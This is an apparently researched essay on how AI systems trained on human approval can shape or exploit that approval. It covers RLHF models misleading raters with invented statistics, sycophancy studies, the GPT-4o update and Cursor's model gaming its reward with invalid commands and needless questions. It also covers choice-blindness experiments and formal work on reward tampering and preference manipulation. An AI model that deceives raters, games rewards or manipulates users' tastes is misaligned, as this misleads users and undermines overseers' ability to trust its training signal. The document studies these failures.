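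*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known right answers to test whether training on approval also makes a model better at fooling real people.

In the first task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right and could consult the passage. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check it and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

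These people judged the results but did not supply the reward. For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried a general reward model, trained on public votes comparing chatbots, and a specific one, trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

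| Task and reward | Change in approval | Rater error, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passages, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly rose in any of the three cases. With the specific reward model, people judging the trained model did worse than chance.

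The trained model defended wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. Its programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the official tests but typically failed the first test the rater wrote.

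Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's outputs harder to judge. The same people assessed the model before and after RLHF, and between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the setup, made more mistakes on the later version, despite spending at least as long on it. The researchers write that RLHF weakens people's ability to evaluate, but the change was in the outputs and not in the raters' skill, which makes this an exploited error. As a check, they trained a model on true correctness instead, and it got more answers right and misled people far less often.

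Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since questioned whether the training was realistic. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they examined the original code and found that it cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the text. The reward models did not receive the passage at all, so they could reward a persuasive argument without being able to check whether it was true. In the programming task, the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

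Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer language model, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer language model, accuracy was close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the cuts explain why the model failed to learn the task, but they don't fully explain the original result.

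The re-examination covered only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests on people. Wen's team replied that limited information is part of the design, since real raters can't check everything either. That is true of many raters, but it doesn't explain why the model itself should be unable to read the passage. The experiment is still good evidence that a model can learn to mislead people when its training rewards persuasion and gives it little chance of being right, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general danger, and one of them, Carroll, also co-led the study with simulated users. They think the danger is greater when companies train on reactions from users rather than from paid raters.

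*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that two other small Llama models became more indifferent to the truth after RLHF.

### How much sycophancy comes from approval

Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on raters who like agreement. Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that this is only part of the explanation.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. A model first learns to predict text, then imitates example answers, and then learns from preferences. On three tests, the models were at least 92% as sycophantic before preference training as after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

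The results vary by test. After preference training, Tülu 3 agreed with users' opinions 92.0% of the time, up from 84.8%, but gave up a correct answer under pressure 45.1% of the time, down from 50.9%. In another model, OLMo 3, agreement rose most after preference training, during a stage that rewards answers a program can check.

This weakens the case against preference training, but approval could still be a cause of sycophancy. OpenAI says the example answers used in its training come from people or existing models. If an existing model has learned sycophancy from approval, a new model can learn it by imitating that model's answers. The three models also learned from fixed sets of preferences, not from repeated rounds of user reactions.

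Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta studied three large collections of human choices between answers in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They point out that agreeing with a user is a fault only when she is wrong or needs to hear a qualification. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in the second and 1.5 in the third. The difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

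More worryingly, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, favoured the more agreeable answer to mistaken claims about morals and relationships by 23.4 points. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values, raters from five countries favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. The bias therefore depends on who the raters are and what they think their task is.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found two sources of sycophancy that involve no human rating. When automated judges rewarded values such as empathy and social harmony, a small model's rate of inappropriate agreement was 3 percentage points higher than when the instructions played those values down. Placing a user's profile directly before their question raised the rate by 7 points across 14 models, so a chatbot can become more sycophantic towards a particular person without further training.

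Sycophancy remains common, however much of it comes from ratings. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which the blogger Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, reports that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

### Why users approve of agreement

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. People with a sycophantic chatbot rated its answers about 9% higher than people with a more critical one rated theirs, and were more convinced afterwards that they had been in the right.

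Their view of the conflict had changed, but their standard for judging chatbots may not have. To detect a change in the response function, Cheng and colleagues would have had to ask both groups to rate the same new answers afterwards.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' discussions, describes people who noticed a chatbot's flattery, stopped talking to it about anything personal, and used it only for practical tasks. One user warned that lonely people come to accept the flattery. That would be an induced response, but a single comment is very weak evidence.

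Users who stop using a chatbot may matter more, because their leaving can shift the ratings even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose 50 users like flattery and approve of 80% of flattering answers, while another 50 dislike it and approve of 20%. The average approval is 50%. If half of the second group leave, the average rises to (50 × 80% + 25 × 20%) / 75, or 60%, and the company might conclude that users had come to like flattery.

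### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of a product becoming too agreeable followed OpenAI's April 2025 update to its chatbot. The company finished releasing it on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and had changed the chatbot's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

OpenAI blames the thumbs-up button only in part. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI says that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

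A modest change in the weights of the training signals can change which response scores higher. Suppose the main signal scores criticism of the applicant's letter one point above praise, and thumbs-up data scores praise two points above criticism. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and thumbs-up data 0.2, criticism scores higher by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, praise scores higher by 0.2.

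OpenAI released the model despite its testers' doubts because trial users' ratings, choices between answers and amount of use all looked positive. But the model had been trained partly on approval, and these measurements also tracked approval, so a weakness that had distorted the training could distort the check in the same way. The company had no specific test for sycophancy then. It has since promised to add one and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

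The update can't have influenced the thumbs-up ratings used to train it, because users gave those ratings before it existed. Months of using earlier versions might have changed some of those users, but OpenAI has published nothing that would settle this. A liking for agreement that users already had would be enough to explain the ratings.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with answers that please at first and disappoint later. It could also create a new problem, because a chatbot that gradually lowers a user's standards would score well too.

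### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

The best-known result of Meta's experiment with heart reactions is the increase in goodbyes, but Han and colleagues also found that both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Both changes probably have the same cause, since hearts tend to come at the end of a conversation and a question keeps it going.

The answers also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, though not longer. When a user said thank you, the original chatbot wished them well for the rest of the day, while the answer that the reward model preferred wished them a blessed day filled with joy, love and positivity.

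Meta had reason to choose this signal, because new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. An increase of 10 percentage points in hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of being active, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. But hearts were a weak indicator of accuracy, and the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request, because users rarely leave a heart on a refusal. Filtering the data barely reduced the penalty on refusals, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it.

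A lighter version of the training raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and lowered helpfulness by 4%, compared with 28% and 16% for the strongest version. The model trained this way also said "bye" more often than the baseline, in 2.0% of answers, but did not repeat it turn after turn. Hearts were rare even with the strongest version, which raised the rate from about 100 per 100,000 answers to about 128.

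The cheerful tone and the missing questions, like the goodbyes, fit habits users already had. But the largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People who use a chatbot as a companion may return every day and grow used to its tone, so a study of lasting changes in users could start with them.

### A coding model updated every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI model called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trains the model on the behaviour of programmers at work. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects users' responses to the current model, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases it. In a live comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies.

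The model also learned two tricks. It works by issuing commands that read files or run programs. Cursor originally threw out examples that contained an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid a bad score by issuing one when a task was likely to go badly. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

The model's second trick was to ask users to clarify their requests instead of attempting risky edits. It did this because part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. The company noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

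Neither trick required any change in the users. The first exploited a flaw in Cursor's rule for discarding data, not human judgement. The second exploited a gap in how the company turned users' behaviour into a score. It was harder to spot than an invalid command because a clarifying question is often the right response.

Cursor's earlier model, Tab, suggests code as the user types. The company reports that a version trained on users' choices made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. Users benefited from seeing fewer unwanted suggestions, but the higher rate does not mean that the number of useful ones rose.

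Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users, because people who are trying to get work done will notice it, and each attempt then becomes a kind of bug report. As they say themselves, this depends on the reward truly capturing what users want. The argument works well for failures that programmers can see, such as code that doesn't run. It works less well for a hidden security flaw, which may stay in the code for months and count as a success.

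This loop could also change how users behave. A programmer who has accepted hundreds of good edits may stop reading them carefully. She would then keep more edits even if their quality had not improved, and the next version would be trained on those less careful approvals. Cursor's published figures cannot distinguish this effect from an improvement in the edits. The company could check by having experts review a sample of accepted edits over several months.

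### Whether better data would solve the problem

A sceptic could say that these are ordinary measurement errors. Every measure of quality has flaws, a system that optimises it will find them, and engineers can fix them as they appear. On this view, there is no need to treat human feedback as learned behaviour.

Much of the evidence supports the sceptic. In the passage experiment, accuracy improved only when the models were given the full text. Cursor removed both tricks by correcting the reward. Chatbot Arena visitors liked responses that agreed with mistaken moral claims, but raters in the collection designed for diverse values did not. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend recruiting more representative raters and balancing the data so that it does not reward agreeing with users who need correcting.

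But people can only fix errors they notice. OpenAI's measurements looked good until the update reached the public. The filter in the booking conversations removed the obvious lies but left the subtler steering. Cursor caught its model's excessive questions because it was already tracking how often the model edited code. In each case, correcting the error required information that the approval signal did not contain.

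*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that correcting sycophancy by making a model less responsive to users can also stop it from changing its answer when a user is right. If the applicant points out that her letter does mention the main requirement in its second paragraph, the chatbot should agree with her.

The sceptic's reply is also weaker for induced responses. A rater who overlooks a false claim can correct her rating given more time or a better source, but more time would not help a rater who has gradually come to prefer praise, because she has overlooked nothing. Recruiting more people like her would only give the reward model a more precise estimate of the same preference. Better data could help only if it included evidence from outside the loop, such as the judgement of people who had not used the chatbot, or whether the applicant got an interview.

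## People who defend ratings they did not give

A company that suspects its raters' standards have shifted could ask them to explain their ratings. The answers would help only if people know where their judgements come from, and experiments on *choice blindness* give reason to doubt that they do. In these experiments, a person chooses between two options, and the experimenter secretly presents the rejected option as the chosen one. Many people accept it and explain why they preferred it.

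### Explaining the wrong photograph

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for reasons. Three times with each participant, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants objected immediately to 13% of the 354 swaps. Including those they mentioned in interviews afterwards, they detected at most 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike.

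Independent judges found participants' explanations for swapped photographs as confident, detailed and emotional as their explanations for real choices. Some participants praised a feature that only the swapped-in face had. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the swapped-in photograph looked solemn. Of the participants who noticed no swap, 84% believed they would have noticed one.

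Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people also invent most of their explanations for real choices. The experiment does not establish this, because someone can forget which face she picked and still know what she likes in a face. It does show that a confident, detailed explanation is poor evidence that the person made the choice she is explaining.

### Swapped chatbot answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on people rating AI answers. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of answers and had to justify ten of their choices in writing. Each justification page showed a single answer and identified it as their choice, but four of the ten were answers they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of these 200 swaps, or 9%.

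In one case, the question was why Lucifer is known as the morning star. The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, but the page instead showed one that called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the Moon. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate.

Wu used language models to sort the justifications, with manual checks.

| Justification | What it referred to | Share of swaps |
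|---|---|---|
| Detected | The participant said that this was not her choice | 9% |
| Accepted | Something only the swapped-in answer contained | 21% |
| Recall | Something only the original choice contained | 34.5% |
| Generic | Nothing specific, for example "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

Participants therefore clearly made up a reason in only 42 of the 182 swaps they did not flag. In 69, they were still describing the answer they had originally chosen. The generic justifications fit either answer. Wu treats the 69 cases as a sign of implicit memory, but some participants may have remembered what they liked and written it down without rereading the page.

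Eleven participants objected to at least one swap. Nine others objected to none but described the swapping in a questionnaire at the end, so 40% of participants showed some awareness of it. The nine may have noticed at the time and kept quiet, or realised only when answering the questionnaire.

### People who notice and keep quiet

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, argue that people often notice a swap but keep quiet about it. They ran a computer version of the choice-blindness experiment in which 41 people chose between colour photographs and 23 chose between faces, with eight swaps each. Participants objected to 56% of the photograph swaps and 60% of the face swaps. The researchers then told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. Of the swaps they had let pass, participants identified 83% of those with photographs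 but only 29% of those with faces, or about two-thirds overall.

Many of the people who sometimes kept quiet about a photograph swap said they thought they had pressed the wrong key. Nine of the ten people who never objected to a swap had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, were also larger after swaps, including swaps they did not mention.

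The evidence is strong for the photographs, because participants wrongly picked out only 3% of the unswapped pairs. It is weaker for the faces, where they wrongly picked out 9%. The pupil data are inconclusive, since a person's brain may register a mismatch without the person becoming aware of it.

Participants who notice a swap but keep quiet can't account for all the missed swaps. Vogel's (2024) doctoral thesis, *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, describes an experiment in which 200 people chose between faces online. Half of them knew that the program would swap some of their choices and had been told to catch the swaps. They still missed 24% of them, compared with 58% in the group that wasn't warned. People who are trying to catch swaps have no reason to hide the ones they see, so at least some of the misses were real failures to notice.

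A replication in Singapore resembles Wu's experiment more closely, because its 32 participants typed their explanations. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, report that participants objected to 17% of swaps at the time, but 75% of participants had reported a problem by the end of the session. Some of the later reports may have been guesses, but Wu's 9% probably still understates how many swaps people noticed.

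Wu considers it unimportant for AI training whether a rater notices and says nothing or doesn't notice at all, because the record is the same either way. But the difference matters to a company that wants to question its raters, because a rater who kept quiet can still say what she saw if asked directly.

### Language models as judges

Developers often use language models to compare answers in place of people. Wu tested fifteen such models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are well behind the best current models. Each model first chose between two answers and gave its reasons. In the version closest to choice blindness, Wu then calmly told the model it had made the opposite choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so 4% to 33% of the time.

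The task was easier for the models than for people, because the first choice and the reasons for it were still in the conversation. When Wu had the models give their first choice without reasons, acceptance of the false statements rose significantly in four of the fifteen, most of all in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false statement, presumably by going back to the two answers.

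Social pressure had a much larger effect. The message stated the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model gave in 91.4% of the time. This figure covers thirteen models because a coding error spoiled the condition for the other two. A model that gives in may still have an accurate record of its first choice, so this is sycophancy rather than choice blindness.

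The pressure result is more worrying for training. Software normally records a model's choice without reporting it back to the model, so a model would rarely encounter a calm false statement about what it chose. But a hint about which answer the developer prefers could easily end up in a judge's instructions.

Wu also reports that models accepted false statements more often when their preference was weak. But the experiment counted a preference as weak whenever the model disagreed with the original human label, and a model can disagree with that label and still be quite sure of its choice.

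### What flipped labels do to a reward model

For the third experiment, Wu used 160,800 existing human comparisons of AI answers instead of recruiting raters. Wu flipped the recorded choice in some of them at random and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the result. Wu measured the *reward margin*, the average score gap between the answer people had preferred and the one they had rejected, on comparisons left unflipped. Halving the margin took flips in 16.3% of the training labels for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

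Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, changed little when few labels were flipped. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and 4.5 points with 30%. It dropped to chance only when 50% were flipped.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this. If people prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, the score gap is 1. If 10% of the labels flip at random, A wins 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 27%, or about 68% of the time, and the fitted gap shrinks to about 0.8. With 30% flipped, A wins 59% of the time and the gap is about 0.4. A still scores higher in both cases, so accuracy does not change. The order is lost only when half the labels flip, because A then wins half the time.

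A halved margin is therefore less alarming than it sounds. If every gap shrank in proportion, a developer could compensate by training harder on the scores. But random flips also add noise. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model ordered 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy barely changed because most of these differences cancelled out. Judging by the figures, about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

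Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers and used the model trained on the original labels to judge the picks. With half the labels flipped, the picks were no better than random, although the flawed model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more answers. Neither result is surprising, because labels carry no information when half of them are flipped, and the highest of 64 scores is always at least as high as the highest of the first 32. Still, a developer who watched only the rising scores would think the selection was working.

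### A missed swap is not a bad label

In Wu's first experiment, participants did not object to 91% of the swaps, but they had made their choice before the justification page appeared. A participant who defended the wrong answer had already given a label that reflected her real choice, and in ordinary rating nobody swaps the answers. The 91% is therefore not the share of labels that are wrong. Combining it with Wu's finding that flips in 16% to 33% of labels halve the margin does not show that human labels are in serious trouble.

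Raters' failure to notice would matter if something other than an experimenter had recorded the wrong choice. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. If a similar bug affected human ratings, a company that showed raters their recorded choices and asked for comments would probably miss many of the errors.

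Wu also suggests that many labels may be unstable, because participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. But people with settled opinions can still disagree with each other, so measuring instability would require showing the same person the same pair again, which Wu lists as future work. Choices between faces can be quite stable. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), participants who chose again in the same session repeated 93.3% of their unswapped choices.

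An unstable choice also has a different effect from a flipped label. A rater who can hardly tell two answers apart will pick each about half the time, and the formula correctly turns this into a score gap near zero. Wu found that flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact, and argues that people are also most open to a swap on close pairs. However, the experiment reversed every one of the close pairs, whereas hesitant raters would get many of them right.

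### Interviews as an audit

Better questions can help people remember what they chose. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the card trick with 30 people. After one of the swapped choices, the interviewer put the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes guiding the participant back through the moment of choosing before turning it over. The interviewer asked how the participant had looked at the faces and what happened next, but never why they had chosen. Participants detected 80% of the swaps after such an interview, counting those they reported later, and 33% without one.

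The comparison has weaknesses. The interviewer knew which photographs were false, and only about 25 choices had the long interview. More importantly, the participants had spent up to 45 minutes recalling one face before they saw the other, which would help anyone spot a swap. The comparison shows that people can recall a recent choice in detail, but not that they can identify what caused it. The job applicant might describe exactly how she read a chatbot's answer and which sentence pleased her without knowing that months of praise had made her fond of such sentences.

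An interview of this length after every rating would also be far too expensive. A company could use it on a small sample if it asked soon after the choice and before showing the rater the recorded choice.

Short, open questions reveal much less. If the 2005 experiment had ended its interviews after asking whether anything seemed odd, it would have recorded only one additional detection.

When raters do object, they may be mistaken. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people dragged a cursor to the face they preferred. In one condition, the program pushed the cursor off course and switched the two faces, so participants ended up with the face they wanted after what felt like a wrong movement. They rejected that face 59% of the time, with high confidence, and became much less likely to choose it later.

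### When the false record changes the next choice

A swap can also affect what people choose afterwards. In the 2013 experiment, Johansson and colleagues had 40 participants choose from the same pairs of faces a second time, this time without swaps. The participants repeated only 56.6% of the choices that the experimenter had swapped, compared with 93.3% of the unswapped ones. When they had not noticed the swap, they repeated only 43.8%, so they picked the face they had first rejected more often than not.

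56.6% is the fairer figure, because people may miss swaps mainly when they have little preference to begin with. Believing that they had chosen the rejected face apparently made people like it more, and the extra time spent looking at it does not seem to explain the change. In a second experiment, participants who held the rejected face for ten seconds without any deception later repeated 78.3% of their choices, while those who were handed it as their own choice repeated about 62%.

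The effect may not last. Taya and colleagues had participants rate each face separately after making their choices, and again online about two weeks later. On the first day, participants rated the chosen face 0.91 standard deviations higher than the rejected one if they had explained their real choice, but only 0.38 higher if they had explained a swapped one. Two weeks later, the gaps were nearly the same, at 0.58 and 0.55.

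Choice blindness more plausibly affects training data through later choices. Suppose the chatbot's memory wrongly records that the applicant prefers encouraging comments, and the chatbot shows her this note before each answer. If she accepts the note as her own opinion, her next ratings may move towards it. Those ratings would be sincere and correctly recorded, but induced by the note. Wu did not ask participants to compare the swapped answers again, so the experiment does not show whether later choices shift with text as they do with faces.

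## Conditions under which an AI cannot influence its feedback

A false note in the chatbot's memory would change the applicant's ratings by accident, but a system trained to earn high ratings can also earn them by changing the person who gives them. Since 2019, researchers have tried to define mathematically when a learning system gains nothing by influencing its feedback. Their conditions rule out some harmful behaviour, but developers must still decide whether to count a person's judgements from before or after she changed.

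### One choice over ten days

Suppose the chatbot helps the applicant with her letters for ten days in one of two ways. With A, it gives the kind of comments she already likes and earns 1 point of approval a day, or 10 in total. With B, it earns nothing on the first day but changes her taste, and then earns 2 points on each of the other nine days, or 18. Judged by her original taste, those nine days would be worth only 0.5 points each, or 4.5.

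If we score each day by her taste on that day, B gets 18 and A gets 10, but if we use her original taste throughout, A still gets 10 and B gets 4.5.

Very different stories fit these numbers. The chatbot may spend the first day persuading her that she is too talented to need criticism, and then praise every letter. Or it may spend the first day on a dull lesson about what employers look for, so that she comes to value detailed criticism that would have bored her before. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that the same mathematical problem can look like manipulation or help, depending on the story attached to it.

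### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn what to aim for while they act. A reward function scores every possible course of events. A learning process is a rule, P(R | h), that gives the probability that R is the right reward function after a history h of actions and observations.

Their main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal and is worth 10 points, while medicine is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by deciding which parent to ask.

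A learning process is *riggable* if the system's behaviour affects which reward function it learns on average. It is *unriggable* if this average is the same for every policy π, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions:

average of R, weighted by P(h | π) × P(R | h) = the same for every π

A process is *uninfluenceable* if it meets a stronger condition:

P(R | h) = sum over all possible worlds w of P(R | w) × P(w | h)

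Here the right reward function depends only on what the world is like, and the history only provides evidence about the world. If the child knows that the parents agree but not what they will say, asking either parent only reveals a fact.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function if the set of possible worlds is large enough. But an unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns a reward for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The program does best to swap them and lose on purpose, because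 losing is easier than winning.

Riggable processes can produce behaviour that is worse by every standard the system might learn. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother. Asking her then earns 9 points instead of 10 under the banking goal, and 0 instead of 1 under the medical goal. The child still asks her, because her answer leads to the banking goal and 9 points, while the father's leads to the medical goal and 1 point. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some consistent relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward in this way.

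A system may also avoid learning which goal it should pursue. In one simulation, both parents would have told the program to be a doctor rather than a banker, so it scored highest by not asking. Without asking, it gave each goal a weight of one half, so it collected the banker's money and scored 4.9 points by its own measure. Its score was −0.1 under the doctor goal alone. A chatbot might similarly score higher by never asking a question whose answer would lower its score.

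In the ten-day example, suppose the chatbot learns the applicant's taste from her ratings and then judges the whole period by that taste. With A it learns her original taste, and with B it learns her changed taste, so the process is riggable. If she would still give the first day 0 after her taste changed, B scores 18 and A scores 10.

Armstrong and colleagues propose using the reward function that the system would have learned under a fixed default policy. They compare the reward function to a message in an envelope. A system that must maximise whatever reward the envelope contains in an hour can write the message itself. Doing so achieves nothing if the system must instead maximise what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the system on. Under this proposal, if the applicant's taste would have stayed the same without the chatbot, B scores 4.5 and the chatbot chooses A.

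The remedy requires developers to decide a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the system is running. Developers of commercial systems often make such changes. Cursor, for example, changed its coding model's reward in response to the model's behaviour.

### Feedback tampering as a causal diagram

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the problem with *causal influence diagrams*. These use squares for the system's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else, with arrows showing what can affect what. *Feedback tampering* means that the system influences how people train or update its reward function. In the ten-day example, the first day's output can affect later approval by two routes:

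output on day 1 → her letter → approval on day 2
output on day 1 → her taste → approval on day 2

A system can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. The applicant's taste lies on such a path. This doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible. For example, if B earned 1 point a day after the first day, its total would be 9, and the chatbot would do better with A even though the diagram would look the same.

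Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that should push diamonds into a goal area. Its reward function wrongly rewards rocks until the program visits the user, who corrects the error. The program can also step on tiles that change the reward for each object. A standard program gets the most reward by making both rocks and diamonds rewarding and collecting them all.

One remedy is to have the system judge its plans by its current reward function instead of future ones. On day 1, the chatbot would score all ten days by the applicant's original taste and choose A. But the effect depends on how the system predicts its own later behaviour. If it expects to follow a different reward function after a change, it has a reason to prevent the change. Such a program avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, and such a chatbot would have a reason to stop the applicant's taste from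 developing. If the system plans as though its current reward function will always guide it, it has no reason to cause or prevent a change. A program that plans this way lets the user correct it and collects diamonds.

Another remedy treats what the user really wants as a hidden fact and her feedback as evidence about it. The system then has no incentive to influence the feedback except to make it more informative, although Everitt and colleagues warn that this could lead to forceful questioning. Nobody can directly observe what people really want, so designers must also specify how feedback relates to it. In the ten-day example, before using the method, they would have to settle the disputed question of whether approval of 2 points a day shows what the applicant really wants or only how much she has changed.

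The proofs for judging plans by the current reward function assume that the reward function affects the world only through the system's actions. This is plausible when the reward function is a file on a company's computer, but doubtful when it is a person's taste. The applicant's taste affects which letters she sends and which jobs she gets. If the chatbot's reward also depended on those results, the chatbot could gain from changing her taste even if it scored every letter by her original taste.

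*MONA* (2025) describes a later method that trains a system to consider only the immediate reward for each action and approval based on the action's expected future effects, so the system has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. On day 1, A earns 1 point and B earns 0, so the chatbot would choose B only if the approver thought the lesson worthwhile. The chatbot would still have an incentive to influence the approval for its current action, so flattery within a single answer remains possible.

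### Reward functions that change

Carroll and colleagues make the person's changing mind part of the problem. In their model, a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, θ stands for everything about her that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the situation and θ:

(situation, θ) and action → (new situation, new θ)
reward = R_θ(situation, action, new situation)

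A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every θ that the person could come to have. Suppose A is worth only 0.5 points a day by the applicant's changed taste. Then A is better by her original taste (10 points to 4.5), but B is better by her changed taste (18 to 5), so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for choosing a policy. The table applies five of them to the example, assuming that her taste would not have changed without the chatbot.

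| Standard | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste on each day | 10 | 18 |
| Her taste at the end | 10 | 18 |
| Her original taste | 10 | 4.5 |
| The taste she would have had without the chatbot | 10 | 4.5 |
| The first day's approval only | 1 | 0 |

Recommender systems that learn from clicks over long periods roughly follow the first standard. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual RLHF for chatbots to the second, because raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to influence them.

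Both of these standards can reward manipulation. In one of the team's examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. He would score the first one −100, but it would turn him into a believer who scores each later one +100, so influencing him yields a net gain from the third step. A theorem generalises this to cases with two possible tastes and an irreversible change between them. If the person's average approval can be higher after the change than it could ever be without the change, a system that maximises approval over a long enough period will cause the change. In the ten-day example, B earns 2(n − 1) points over n days and A earns n, so B is ahead from day 3.

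Shortening the period over which a system optimizes does not reliably stop it from influencing its feedback. Clickbait attracts attention immediately but reduces trust later, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead will use it, while one that optimizes further ahead may not.

Judging by the original taste has different problems. If Bob is already a believer when training starts, the system will keep him one, even if he later changes his mind. This standard can also encourage influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition helps him become a poet and keeps him one.

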